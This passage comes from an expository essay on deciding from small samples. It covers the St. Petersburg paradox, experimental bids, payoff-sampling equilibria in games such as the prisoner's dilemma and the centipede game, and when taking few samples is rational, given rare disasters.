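If the prize for k flips is 4^k instead of 2^k, it adds 2^k to the expected utility. The contributions from prizes with a probability of at least 1/n add up to 2n − 2, so the planner's valuation grows in proportion to the budget instead of its logarithm. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the valuation of this game, while it adds only about 1 to the valuation of the original.

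Gut and Martin-Löf (2015), in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, prove a limit theorem that covers this case. As the number of samples n grows through powers of 2, the sample average divided by n converges in distribution. The limit is random rather than constant, so Feller's law has no counterpart here. The median valuation is about 6,600 with a thousand samples and 6.7 million with a million. The valuation is below 2.4n in about a quarter of runs and above 24n in another quarter.

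A tail discounter with the matching threshold of 0.69/n would give lower values. With n = 1,000, it values the original game at about 10.6 and the quadrupling game at about 3,200, which is half the planner's median for that game. The threshold fits gambles with one rare prize, but the St. Petersburg game has an endless series of rare prizes, and the planner usually draws at least one that the discounter ignores or counts only in part. The planner therefore typically values the game more highly than the discounter, its closest match among the explicit rules.

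### What people bid

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, offered 20 students a play for real money and asked 220 people what they would pay for a hypothetical one. The smallest prize was $1, so values are half those in the original game above. The median bid was $1.75 for the real game and $1.50 for the hypothetical one.

These are the bids one would expect from people who imagine a single play and offer what it pays. Such a planner, with a budget of one sample, would bid $1 half of the time, $2 a quarter of the time and more in the remaining quarter. The hypothetical bids divide up almost the same way:

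| Bid | Share of the 220 people | One-sample planner |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | 49.1% | 50% |
| Over $1 and up to $2 | 25.5% | 25% |
| Over $2 | 25.5% | 25% |

The match may be partly luck. One dollar and two dollars are natural bids for anyone who looks at the smallest prizes, and 40 people bid less than $1, even though every simulated play would pay at least that much. But 13 of the 254 comments in which participants explained their bids described some kind of simulation. One person bid $2 after flipping a coin in their pocket a few times.

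Hayden and Platt's own explanation is the median heuristic, on which people value the game at its median payoff instead of its mean. Half of all plays pay $1 and half pay $2 or more, so any figure from $1 to $2 is a median, and the convention is to use $1.50. They tested this by changing the game in three ways:

- They stopped the game after a maximum of 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips. Its expected value ranged from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bid was always $1.50 or $2.
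- They offered 10, 100 or 1,000 plays. People bid more per play for longer series, although the expected value of each play is the same.
- They scaled all the prizes up or down, and the bids changed in proportion.

The median heuristic predicts all three results. The median doesn't change when long games are cut off, and it scales with the prizes. For a series of plays, the heuristic uses the median of the average payoff, which rises with the number of plays. This is also the typical valuation of a planner that draws one sample for each play in the series. It is about $4.60 for 100 plays and $6.30 for 1,000, and people bid somewhat more than the median for both.

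A one-sample planner can reproduce this pattern only if its one sample is a simulated run of the whole series. If it simulates a single play and multiplies the payoff by the number of plays, it offers the same price per play for 1,000 plays as for one.

Mattalia's results on truncation look different. He asked 1,465 economics students in Turin about two games with the same prizes as Hayden and Platt's, but in euros. On average they offered €3.08 for a version that pays nothing if the first seven tosses are all tails, and €5.08 for the full game. The students answered one question straight after the other, which may have encouraged them to give a higher figure for the second.

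The two studies also report different statistics. If each of the 1,465 students had imagined one play and bid what it paid, their median bid would have been about the same for both games, but their average would typically have been around €3.50 for the short game and €6.50 for the full one, because a few high bids can raise an average. The data therefore don't rule out single-sample bidding, though cautious people who bid less than their estimate of the expected value could produce similar averages.

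Another experiment suggests a larger number of samples. According to Mattalia, Neugebauer found in 2010 that people offered no more for longer games than for one limited to five tosses, as if they ignored probabilities below 1/32. A planner would need about 22 samples to have an even chance of seeing a game that lasts more than five tosses.

### Sampling the big prizes more often

Both the median heuristic and plain sampling imply that people give little thought to the huge prizes. In *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019) object that people usually overestimate the probability of extreme events. Under their alternative, sample-based expected utility, people can imagine extreme outcomes too often and still bid little.

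In their model, a person with s samples draws each outcome o with a probability proportional to

P(o) × |U(o)| × √(1 + 1/(|U(o)|√s))

For large utilities, the square root is close to 1, so the person samples outcomes roughly in proportion to probability times the size of the utility. Unlike representative sampling, this requires a correction, so the person takes a weighted average of the sampled utilities, weighting each outcome by its true probability divided by its sampling probability.

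Nobandegani and colleagues assume that a person draws only one sample and that a prize of x dollars has a utility of x^0.35. Under these assumptions, in the game that starts at $1, their model samples a $512 prize about five times as often as it occurs. It samples a prize of $8 or more 23% of the time, while the true probability is 12.5%.

With one sample, however, the correction does nothing, because a weighted average of one number is that number, whatever its weight. The model's estimate is the utility of the outcome it drew, and since it draws big prizes too often, it overestimates the game's value on average.

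The paper reports that the model, run on 1,000 simulated participants, reproduces four of Hayden and Platt's findings: truncation has little effect, bids rise with repetition, typical bids are below twice the smallest prize, and bids depend linearly on prize size. Two of these matches are weaker than they sound.

The simulated bids rise almost linearly with the number of plays, to about $18 for ten. They appear to be bids for the whole series, in which case the price per play hardly changes, whereas Hayden and Platt found that it rises. If they are instead bids per play, they are far too high.

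The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between the smallest prize and the mean bid. But the mean bid stays between $1.50 and $4.50 as the smallest prize goes from $1 to $10, while bids proportional to the prizes would have risen tenfold. The model's bids may be utilities treated as dollars, because multiplying a prize by ten multiplies its utility by only about 2.2.

The utility function also explains much of why the bids are low. With a utility of x^0.35, the game's exact expected utility is finite and equal to that of a sure $2.50. Someone who calculated perfectly would therefore bid about $2.50, so the model predicts a small bid even without sampling, although the game's expected payoff is infinite.

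The model also can't handle the version of the game in which the prizes are utilities. Probability times utility is then 1 for every prize, so the model would have to sample infinitely many prizes with nearly equal probability, and no such probability distribution exists. Nobandegani and colleagues draw their samples with a random walk that visits outcomes in the desired proportions. In this version, the walk would never converge because those proportions don't add up to a finite total. Representative sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities.

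The case for sample-based expected utility therefore rests mostly on evidence about other choices. Its creators say that it explains several other patterns in how people take risks, while the median heuristic is tailored to this one game. For the St. Petersburg bids alone, a single representative sample explains them at least as well, with fewer assumptions.

### Does a finite valuation resolve the paradox?

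The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the paradox as three claims that can't all be true: (1) it is rational to pay more than any finite amount to play, (2) the player knows that the prize will be finite, and (3) it isn't rational to knowingly pay more for something than one will receive. A finite-sample planner never acts on the first claim, but that doesn't show the claim is false.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defend the first claim with a series of shortened games. A game that ends without a prize after ten tails has an expected utility of 10, one that ends after eleven has 11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as each of these, so it must be worth more than any finite amount.

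Resisting this argument requires rejecting one of its steps, for example by denying that a shortened game is always worth its expected utility. The planner gives no reason to reject any step. Its valuations just stop rising with the expected utilities of longer games. With a thousand samples, it values the game that ends after 100 tails at about 12.5, and would typically prefer a sure 20, although that game has an expected utility of 100 and involves nothing infinite. It makes the same error, on a larger scale, when it gives the full game a low value.

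The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, because every term in the sum is positive and the sum grows without limit. Feller's law shows that the averages of repeated plays also grow without limit. Hayden and Platt say that there is no paradox because these averages never settle on a number, which they take to mean that the expected value is undefined. But an expectation is undefined when infinite gains have to be set against infinite losses, and this game has no losses. Vivian (2013), in *Ending the myth of the St Petersburg paradox*, blames a mathematical error in the original calculation, but that calculation is sound.

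Feller's law suggests a price of log2 n per play for a different deal, in which the player agrees to play n times. At that price, the total fee keeps pace with the typical total winnings. *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) points out that the law doesn't show which side benefits at that price, and that finding out requires a limit theorem such as Martin-Löf's. His distribution implies that a player who pays 10 per play for 1,024 plays makes a profit in about 79% of such series.

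In that deal, the price can reasonably depend on n because n is the number of games someone will actually play, whereas the planner's n is only the number of games it imagines. For a single play, Feller's formula gives a price of log2 1 = 0, which can't be right when the smallest prize is 2. Csörgő and Simons see the lack of any fixed fair fee for one game as the heart of the paradox. A planner's valuation can't provide one, because another planner with the same beliefs and values but a larger budget would typically name a higher price.

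Because its valuations are finite, the planner can compare options that might lead to the St. Petersburg game. Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any such option has infinite expected utility, however small the chance of playing. An expected-utility maximiser therefore can't rank two of them by their expected utilities. A planner with a thousand samples typically values a 1 in 10 chance of playing at about 0.9, and values a one-in-a-million chance at zero in 99.9% of runs.

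## How do small-sample choosers behave in games with one another?

A lottery's odds stay the same however many planners consider it, but a player's payoff in a game depends on what the other players choose. If all the players choose from small samples, each player's sampling errors change the odds that the others face.

### Trying each action once

Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, imagine a newcomer to a town who needs a route to work. The newcomer doesn't know which road is most congested, so they try each one once and then stick with the one that was best. They may reject the best road because they tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once they settle on a road, they add to the traffic that later newcomers sample.

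The player can also run the trials in its head. It is then a finite-sample planner whose simulator produces the other players' actions with the right frequencies. Its sample budget is k, the number of trials per action.

Suppose that members of a large population meet in pairs to play a game, and let α(x) be the share who choose action x. A newcomer tests each action once, against a different random opponent each time. Let w(x, α) be the probability that x gives the highest payoff in these tests, with tied actions having equal chances. A payoff-sampling equilibrium is a distribution α for which

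w(x, α) = α(x) for every action x

Newcomers then choose each action as often as the population already does, so the shares stay the same. Every such game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because w changes continuously with α.

Osborne and Rubinstein's first example has two actions:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays a | 2 | 4 |
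| Player plays b | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of the population that plays a. A test of a yields 4 with probability 1 − p, which beats anything b can yield. It yields 2 with probability p, and a then wins only if the test of b yields 1, which has probability 1 − p. In equilibrium,

p = (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

so p is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to what the others do. Here that requires a and b to have the same expected payoff, so 2p + 4(1 − p) = 3p + (1 − p), which gives p = 0.75.

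### When the size of a payoff matters

A player who tries each action once compares single payoffs, so only their ranking matters. If the 4 in the table becomes 4,000,000, the payoff-sampling equilibrium is still 0.62, but the share of b-players in the Nash equilibrium falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 4 million.

With more trials, players add up the payoffs, so their sizes begin to matter. The table shows the share of the population that plays *a* in equilibrium.

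| Trials per action | Prize of 4 | Prize of 4,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 10 | 69% | 84% |
| 100 | 73% | 97% |
| Nash equilibrium | 75% | over 99.9999% |

As with lotteries, the size of the prize stops mattering above a certain point. Once the prize exceeds k + 2, a single meeting with a b-player is enough to make a player choose a. With 100 trials and the larger prize, about 3% of players still choose b because they never met a b-player when they tested a, giving up an expected payoff of over 130,000 for one of about 3.

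A similar limit determines which conventions survive. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both follow the usual convention, V if they both follow a rival one, and 0 if they differ. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, show that for k of 2 or more, the usual convention is stable against a few deviators if V is below k and unstable if V is above k. When V is above k, one lucky meeting with another deviator yields more than k ordinary meetings combined. A poor convention therefore persists more easily in a population that samples more.

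The equilibrium also depends on how many times an action is listed. Listing an action several times gives it several chances to draw a lucky sample, whereas dividing an outcome into several equivalent parts doesn't affect a planner's choice. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, the second action's equilibrium share is 50% if the first action is listed once, 38% if it is listed twice, and about 16% if it is listed ten times. The second action's Nash equilibrium share is 50% in every case.

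### Choosing actions that are always worse

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A planner that draws fresh outcomes for each option can rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, and a player in a game can make the same error because it tests each action against a different opponent. But for a dominated action to persist, newcomers must choose it as often as the population already does.

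Osborne and Rubinstein show that when players try each action once, a strictly dominated action cannot be played in equilibrium if there are two actions, but it can if there are three. In their example, two people each own two books and decide how many to give away, with no promise of a return. Each values their own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3. Giving nothing is strictly dominant, and everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium. In a second equilibrium, 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both. People who tried giving with a generous partner and giving nothing with a selfish one conclude that giving is better.

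The average payoff in this equilibrium is about 3.4, compared with 2 if nobody gives anything. Osborne and Rubinstein also prove that a dominated action is never more common than the action that dominates it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but defecting is strictly dominant. Arigapudi and colleagues set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l, where g and l are positive. In their model, people occasionally test each action k times, with a new opponent each time, and adopt the one with the higher average payoff. A state is globally stable if the population moves to it from any starting mix that includes both actions.

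When k is 1, everyone ends up defecting, as the economist Rajiv Sethi showed in 2000. A player who tries each action once does better by cooperating only if they meet a cooperator when they cooperate and a defector when they defect. If a share x of the population cooperates, the chance of this is x(1 − x), which is less than x, so cooperation dies out.

With more trials, a few cooperators can make cooperation spread. If the share of cooperators, x, is small, someone who tests cooperation k times has a chance of about kx of meeting one. The total payoff from those k tests is then 1 − (k − 1)l, while testing defection against k defectors yields 0. If l is below 1/(k − 1), cooperation wins about kx of the comparisons, and its share grows.

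If g is also below 1/(k − 1), cooperation wins exactly when its tests happen to meet more cooperators than the tests of defection do. Either set of tests is equally likely to be the luckier one, and sometimes they tie, so cooperation wins less than half of the time. Its share in the globally stable state is therefore below 50%:

| Trials per action | g and l must both be below | Share who cooperate |
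|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 41% |
| 100 | 1/99 | 47% |

For fixed payoffs, more sampling eventually eliminates cooperation, because the limits on g and l tighten as k grows. For example, if g and l are both 0.3, the share who cooperate is 0% with one trial, 28% with two, 33% with three and 36% with four. With five trials it drops to 0%, because meeting one more cooperator no longer makes up for the losses to defectors. When g and l are equal, the average payoff equals the share who cooperate, so everyone is worse off with five trials than with two.

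An individual who understands the game can take advantage of the others. In the population that uses four trials, someone who always defects gets about 0.46 per meeting, while a cooperator gets 0.16.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare their predictions with a survey of 29 laboratory sessions in which people played the game once with each partner. On average, 37% of choices were cooperative, which is close to the model's figures. However, the median l in these sessions was 1, and the model predicts no lasting cooperation for any k when l is above 1. Better evidence for the model is that people cooperated less when l was higher but not when g was higher. The model predicts this for small samples, while several rival theories predict that a higher g also reduces cooperation.

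The number of opponents can have the same effect as the number of trials. *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) describes a game in which three players each keep or contribute one unit, and every contribution pays 2/3 to each player. Contributing nothing is dominant, but it is unstable even with one trial per action, because each trial involves two other players and so gives the player testing an action two chances to meet a rare contributor.

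### The centipede game

Cooperation can survive much larger samples in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue. In the version that Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, analyse, continuing costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. With four turns, the possible results are:

| Where the game ends | First player | Second player |
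|---|---|---|
| Stop at turn 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at turn 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Stop at turn 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop at turn 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 4 |

Whoever moves last does better by stopping. The other player should therefore stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. In every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once, although both would gain from continuing for a while.

Sandholm and colleagues study two large populations, one for each role, whose members test every plan and adopt the one that earned most. When everyone stops at the first opportunity, nobody has a reason to change, but this state is unstable with one trial per plan and at least three turns. In the four-turn game, if a small share ε of each population uses each of the two more cooperative plans, a share of about 2ε of those who retest will choose each of those plans. This happens because a tester may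 try a cooperative plan on a cooperative opponent and the other plans on people who stop early.

In any other resting state, play reaches one of the last five endings more than 96% of the time, however long the game is. For games of three to six turns, Sandholm and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such state and that it is stable. They find the same pattern numerically in longer games.

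Stopping at once remains unstable when there are fewer trials than turns. With more trials it is stable, but apparently only against very small disturbances. In the four-turn game with many trials, the simulated populations moved in cycles that still included substantial cooperation at 200 trials per plan.

Osborne and Rubinstein found that players who try each option once rarely stop immediately in a long centipede game if they break ties at random. But they warn that the result assumes players who don't understand the order of moves. The second player may test stopping against someone who ended the game at turn 1, and test continuing against someone who didn't. A player who understood the game would see that this choice matters only if the first player has continued.

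### What many trials leave unchanged

As k grows without limit, payoff-sampling equilibria can approach only Nash equilibria, but some Nash equilibria are never approached. Osborne and Rubinstein give this example:

| | Opponent plays T | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player plays M | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player plays B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If M and B are equally common, all three actions have an expected payoff of 1, so any share for T is compatible with a Nash equilibrium. But players who sample choose T only if their averages for M and B are both below 1. With many trials, each average is below 1 about half the time, so T's share approaches 1/4. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between the three actions, but a sampler usually picks one of the uncertain ones, M or B, however many trials it runs.

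Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, finds a related effect in a model where players observe k opponents' actions, estimate the payoffs and choose with some random error. Actions whose estimated payoffs vary more gain a "variance premium". When samples are large, players behave approximately as if they chose with the same kind of random error in a slightly different game, whose payoffs include this premium and a correction for nonlinear payoffs.

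Mistakes also persist longer if people learn from one another instead of running their own trials. Danenberg and Spiegler (2023), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, assume that a person choosing between two hotels hears about each in proportion to its popularity. ("Representative" refers to this proportion, not to drawing outcomes with the right probabilities.) Fewer people choose the worse hotel, so estimates of its quality are noisier, and more people overrate it.

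Suppose the better hotel's average quality is higher by one standard deviation of a single visit's quality, and each person has 30 reports in total. With 15 reports on each hotel, 0.3% of people choose the worse one. If each hotel's share of the reports instead matches its share of guests, 7.5% do. As the number of reports grows, the error rate falls far more slowly in this case than with equal samples.

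### Fishing from a common pool

Common-pool resource games are a harder test of the theory because they have more players and actions. Each player decides how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery, and everything one player takes reduces the others' payoffs. In one of the two experiments that Cárdenas and colleagues reanalyse, 230 students played ten rounds in groups of five. Each student could take from 1 to 8 units. Taking 8 was strictly dominant, but the group did best if everyone took 1.

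Cárdenas and colleagues compare the stable one-trial equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of imperfect play. In that model, people correctly anticipate how others behave but make random errors, with costlier errors less likely. A parameter sets how often they err, and the researcher chooses its value to fit the data. The sampling model has no such parameter once k is fixed at 1. The table shows the results for some of the students' choices:

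| Units taken | Students | Sampling equilibrium | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 18.9% | 23.8% | 17.3% |

Quantal response and sampling both predict the frequent use of dominated actions in the first experiment, but quantal response fits better. It also fits slightly better in the second experiment, a game by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, if the researcher chooses a new parameter value for that game. If both games must share one value, sampling fits better, with a combined error of 0.0216 compared with 0.0784 for quantal response.

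That comparison is partly unfair, because the parameter depends on the units of the payoffs. In Nash equilibrium, a player earns 320 points per round in the students' game but only 0.66 in Ostrom's. This difference in scale could account for much of the gap between the best-fitting parameter values, which differ by a factor of about 200. Units don't affect a one-trial sampler, because it uses only the ranking of payoffs.

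The sampling model's error was about four times as large for villagers who managed shared resources in daily life as for the students. The villagers chose the efficient action 12% of the time, more than twice as often as the students. Cárdenas and colleagues think norms of restraint explain the difference. In a related paper, *Efficiency and stability of sampling equilibrium in public goods games*, Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas argue that sampling has an advantage over most theories based on concern for others because it can also explain departures from equilibrium that make the group worse off.

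### Selling to people who judge by anecdote

Sellers who understand the sampling rule can make money from buyers who use it. Ran Spiegler studied this in "The Market for Quacks" (2006), a model of healers whose treatments do nothing. His *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017) presents that model as one of three cases in which people value worthless actions because they draw false conclusions about causes.

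Suppose a complaint clears up half the time with or without a worthless remedy, and recovery is worth 1. Each potential patient hears one story about someone who took the remedy and one about someone who didn't. In a quarter of cases, only the treated person recovered, so the patient will pay up to 1. A seller who charges just under 1 therefore earns nearly 0.25 per potential patient. Larger samples protect patients, but slowly. The most the seller can earn is about 0.05 if patients hear ten stories of each kind, and about 0.013 if they hear a hundred.

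Competition doesn't eliminate the profit either. Suppose there are two such sellers, and each patient hears one story about each remedy and one about doing nothing. One patient in eight hears that only the first seller's customer recovered, so that seller can earn nearly 0.125 per potential patient by charging just under 1, whatever the other seller charges.

If buyers instead know that the sellers' products are identical and compare only prices, sampling by the sellers doesn't have this effect. Osborne and Rubinstein show that in this case, two sellers who test each possible price once still end up charging the lowest one, as they would in Nash equilibrium.

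*Becoming a bad doctor* (Szech, 2011) extends Spiegler's model to doctors who differ in skill. The doctors know how good they and their rivals are, but patients rely on anecdotes. In the only equilibrium, every doctor, however bad, makes a profit. In related work on word of mouth, Szech assumes that patients choose the cheapest healer who comes recommended. In an equilibrium where better healers charge more, the benefit to society falls towards zero as the number of healers grows, because patients become more likely to hear a favourable story about a cheap, bad healer.

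## Is it rational to decide from very few samples when thinking is costly?

Every simulated outcome takes time that an agent could spend on something else, so drawing more samples isn't always better. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that people who decide from one or two samples may be drawing the optimal number.

The argument starts from a pattern in human judgment. When people estimate the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their answers are spread out much like real baking times. If each person had considered the whole distribution, the answers would cluster around one best estimate. Instead, each person seems to imagine a cake or two and report the result. Some psychologists object that such a crude method can't count as an approximation to ideal reasoning. By comparison, statisticians often use 100 samples, and may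 use 2,500 or more to avoid discounting rare events.

### Reward per unit of time

Vul and colleagues consider a driver who can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. One route will turn out to be faster, and the driver can simulate the traffic before choosing. Let p be the probability that the better bet is the faster route, so p is at least 1/2. The driver simulates the traffic k times and takes the route that wins most often. For odd k, the chance that the better bet wins the majority is

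q = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over all j above k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k samples. The driver then takes the faster route with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). If p is 0.7, that is 50% with no samples, 58% with one and 61% with three, while a driver who knew p would reach 70%.

The driver doesn't know p, so Vul and colleagues average over all values from 1/2 to 1, treating them as equally likely. For an odd number of samples k, the average accuracy is 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). Accuracy is 50% with no samples, 66.7% with one, 70% with three, 71.4% with five, and never more than 75%. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the improvement that unlimited sampling could. An even number of samples is no better than the odd number below it, because the extra sample can only create ties.

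The best number of samples depends on how long a sample takes compared with acting on the decision. Suppose both take a second, and each choice is between two options, where the correct one earns 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. In 100 seconds, someone who guesses makes 100 choices and earns 50 on average. Someone who takes one sample each time makes only 50 choices, so they can't earn more even if they are always right.

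In general, if acting takes as long as c samples, a decision takes c + k units of time, and the agent should choose the k that maximises expected reward divided by c + k. The average accuracies above give these budgets:

| Time to act, in samples | Best budget if errors cost 1 | Best budget if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 17 |

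Vul and colleagues report that when an error loses as much as a correct choice gains, one sample is best for ratios below 10. When errors lose nothing, they say the ratio must be at least 2 before sampling is worthwhile. The formula gives exact thresholds of 9 and 3, respectively. The best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the ratio, so the agent should take only a few dozen even when sampling takes very little effort.

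They speculate that the ratio is about 10 in many experiments, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint*, also treat time as the main cost, and argue that this makes sampling an especially plausible limit on human thought. But people's samples may be worse than the model assumes, since it requires independent samples with exactly the right probabilities. In two experiments described in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, people listed possible outcomes of gambles before choosing, and the outcomes they listed were biased and dependent on one another.

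### Stopping early

A fixed budget of samples wastes effort when the early ones already settle the choice. If a driver plans to take five samples and the first three all favour the bridge, the last two can't change the decision. Vul and colleagues therefore test two rules that let the agent stop sooner.

Under the sequential probability ratio test, the agent samples until one option leads by T. It picks the better bet with probability

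p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T)

With p = 0.7 and a required lead of two, the agent chooses the better option 84.5% of the time and takes about 3.4 samples on average. Always taking five samples gives 83.7% accuracy. Under the other rule, the accumulator, the agent stops when either option has won T samples, whatever the other's total.

Both rules yield slightly more than a fixed budget when each sample takes few resources, but the average number of samples at the best threshold hardly changes. If errors carry no penalty, that average is still at most one for ratios below 25.

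With more than two options, the agent needs more samples, but a single sample is still best over a wide range of costs, even with 32 options. An agent with many options can also save time by ignoring most of them. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) finds that when total sampling time is short, an agent should divide it among exactly five options, whatever it initially believes about their quality.

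Vul and colleagues also expect people to take more samples when more is at stake. They tested this on 25 experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two events would happen. Their estimate of the number of samples, based on how often people chose the likelier event, was higher in experiments with more money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). Their model predicts this only if an agent faces important and trivial choices together. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the reward per unit of time by ten, however many samples the agent takes, so the best number of samples stays the same.

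### Small samples exaggerate differences

Another possible reason to stop early is that small samples make choices feel easier. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) studies people who learn about two unfamiliar gambles by clicking on boxes to draw outcomes, then choose one to play for money. They usually stop after about seven draws from each box.

In one problem, the first box always pays 3, and the second pays 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Their expected values are 3 and 3.2, so the second box is better by 0.2. But seven draws from the second box contain no prize 48% of the time. The sample averages are then 3 and 0, which makes the first box look better by 3, 15 times the size of the true difference.

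Hertwig and Pleskac call this the amplification effect and prove that it holds on average for any pair of gambles. Suppose the first gamble has the higher expected value. Over many samples, its average lead equals the true difference if samples that favour the second gamble count as negative. Counting every difference as positive can only raise that average. Smaller samples favour the wrong gamble more often, so they usually exaggerate the difference more.

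They also simulated 1,000 pairs of random gambles with an average true difference of 15.2. With two draws from each gamble, the average apparent difference was 23.1, and with ten it was 17.2. Choosing the gamble with the higher sample average picked the better one about 60% of the time with one draw from each, 78% with five and 81% with seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added only two percentage points.

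In an experiment with 265 students, those who had sampled the gambles rated their choices as easier (median 2) than those who had read the exact probabilities (median 3), on a scale where 6 was extremely difficult. A third group, who read descriptions based on the frequencies other students had sampled, gave a median rating of 1. Since this group did no sampling, the result suggests that the exaggerated differences in the samples made the choice easier. However, among the students who did their own sampling, those who drew more found the choice only slightly harder (rank correlation 0.09).

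Making a choice easier does not necessarily make it better, and the exaggerated difference that makes it easier can disappear in a typical run when the prize is rare. In the running example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000 is worth 999 more than the sure 1. With 100 samples, the average apparent difference is about 1,001, barely more than the true one. But in 90.5% of runs the planner never samples the prize and sees a difference of only 1, in favour of the sure option. The simulated accuracy figures are also of little use for such cases, because Hertwig and Pleskac drew the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, capped the prizes at 100, and counted every wrong choice equally, regardless of how much expected value it lost.

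Researchers also disagree about whether small samples can ever lead to better decisions. Klaus Fiedler and Yaakov Kareev (2006) argued that they can if people act only when the evidence in the sample is strong enough. Suppose one option beats another in 60% of comparisons, and a person acts only if one option wins at least 80% of those sampled. With 5 comparisons, they choose the better option 34% of the time and the worse one 9% of the time. With 50, they choose the better one only 0.2% of the time and almost always do nothing, because the 80% requirement stays fixed as the sample grows. A person who chose the more frequent winner would be right 68% of the time with 5 comparisons and over 90% with 50. Evans and Buehner rejected Fiedler and Kareev's conclusion entirely, and Kareev and Fiedler defended it in *Judge for Yourself* (2011).

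### When one error costs far more than the others

The case for one sample depends on an assumption about payoffs. In Vul and colleagues' model, one action is correct in each state, every correct choice earns the same amount, and every error loses the same amount. The best action is therefore the one most likely to be correct, so the agent can choose by a majority of its samples. They leave out harsher penalties because an agent might then do better by not choosing at all. If a correct choice earns 1 and an error loses 2, even an agent that knows the exact probabilities loses on average by choosing when its best action is correct less than 2/3 of the time.

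Rare disasters break the link between the best action and the one that is most often correct. Suppose an option gives a benefit of 1 but also has a probability p of causing a loss of L. The agent can refuse it and get 0. Each sample costs 0.001, and the agent accepts unless at least one of its n samples contains the loss. It then accepts with probability (1 − p)^n, so its expected result is

(1 − p)^n × (1 − pL) − 0.001n

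If p is 0.01 and L is 1,000, the agent loses 9 on average by accepting, even though accepting turns out well 99% of the time. The best number of samples here is about 450, whereas one would be plenty for such a one-sided choice if every error carried the same penalty.

An extra sample changes the decision only if it contains the loss and all the earlier ones missed it. The chance of this is p(1 − p)^n after n samples, and the agent then avoids an expected cost of pL − 1. It should therefore keep adding samples as long as

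p(1 − p)^n × (pL − 1) > 0.001

The table keeps the expected loss, pL, at 10 while making the disaster rarer and larger.

| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Best budget | Chance of noticing the loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 65 | 99.9% | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 448 | 98.9% | −0.55 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 2,197 | 88.9% | −3.20 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% | −9.00 |

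In the last row, accepting is exactly as bad as in the others, but the agent should not sample at all. The first sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the danger and so saving 9. That makes it worth 0.0009, which is less than the agent loses by taking it. Later samples are worth even less, because an earlier one may already have revealed the danger.

Stopping at the first sampled loss doesn't change this. With p = 0.01, the agent needs 100 samples on average to find the loss, at a cost of 0.1. With p = 0.0001, it needs 10,000, at a cost of 10, which is more than the 9 it would lose by accepting without sampling.

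A larger loss can make sampling worthwhile again, but only if the loss grows faster than the probability falls. The loss must exceed 110,000 at a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 10 million at 1 in 100,000, and about a billion at 1 in a million. The motorcyclist from the first section has a 1 in a million chance of losing a billion, which is just below the threshold. With this penalty per sample, and if riding is the default, the best number of samples to take when deciding about the helmet is zero.

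So the best budget can make an agent ignore a risk whose harm far outweighs the benefit. The agent is right to stop sampling, since each further sample would take more effort than it is worth. But finding a rare danger usually takes many samples when outcomes are drawn at their natural frequency.

### Where the agent would get the numbers

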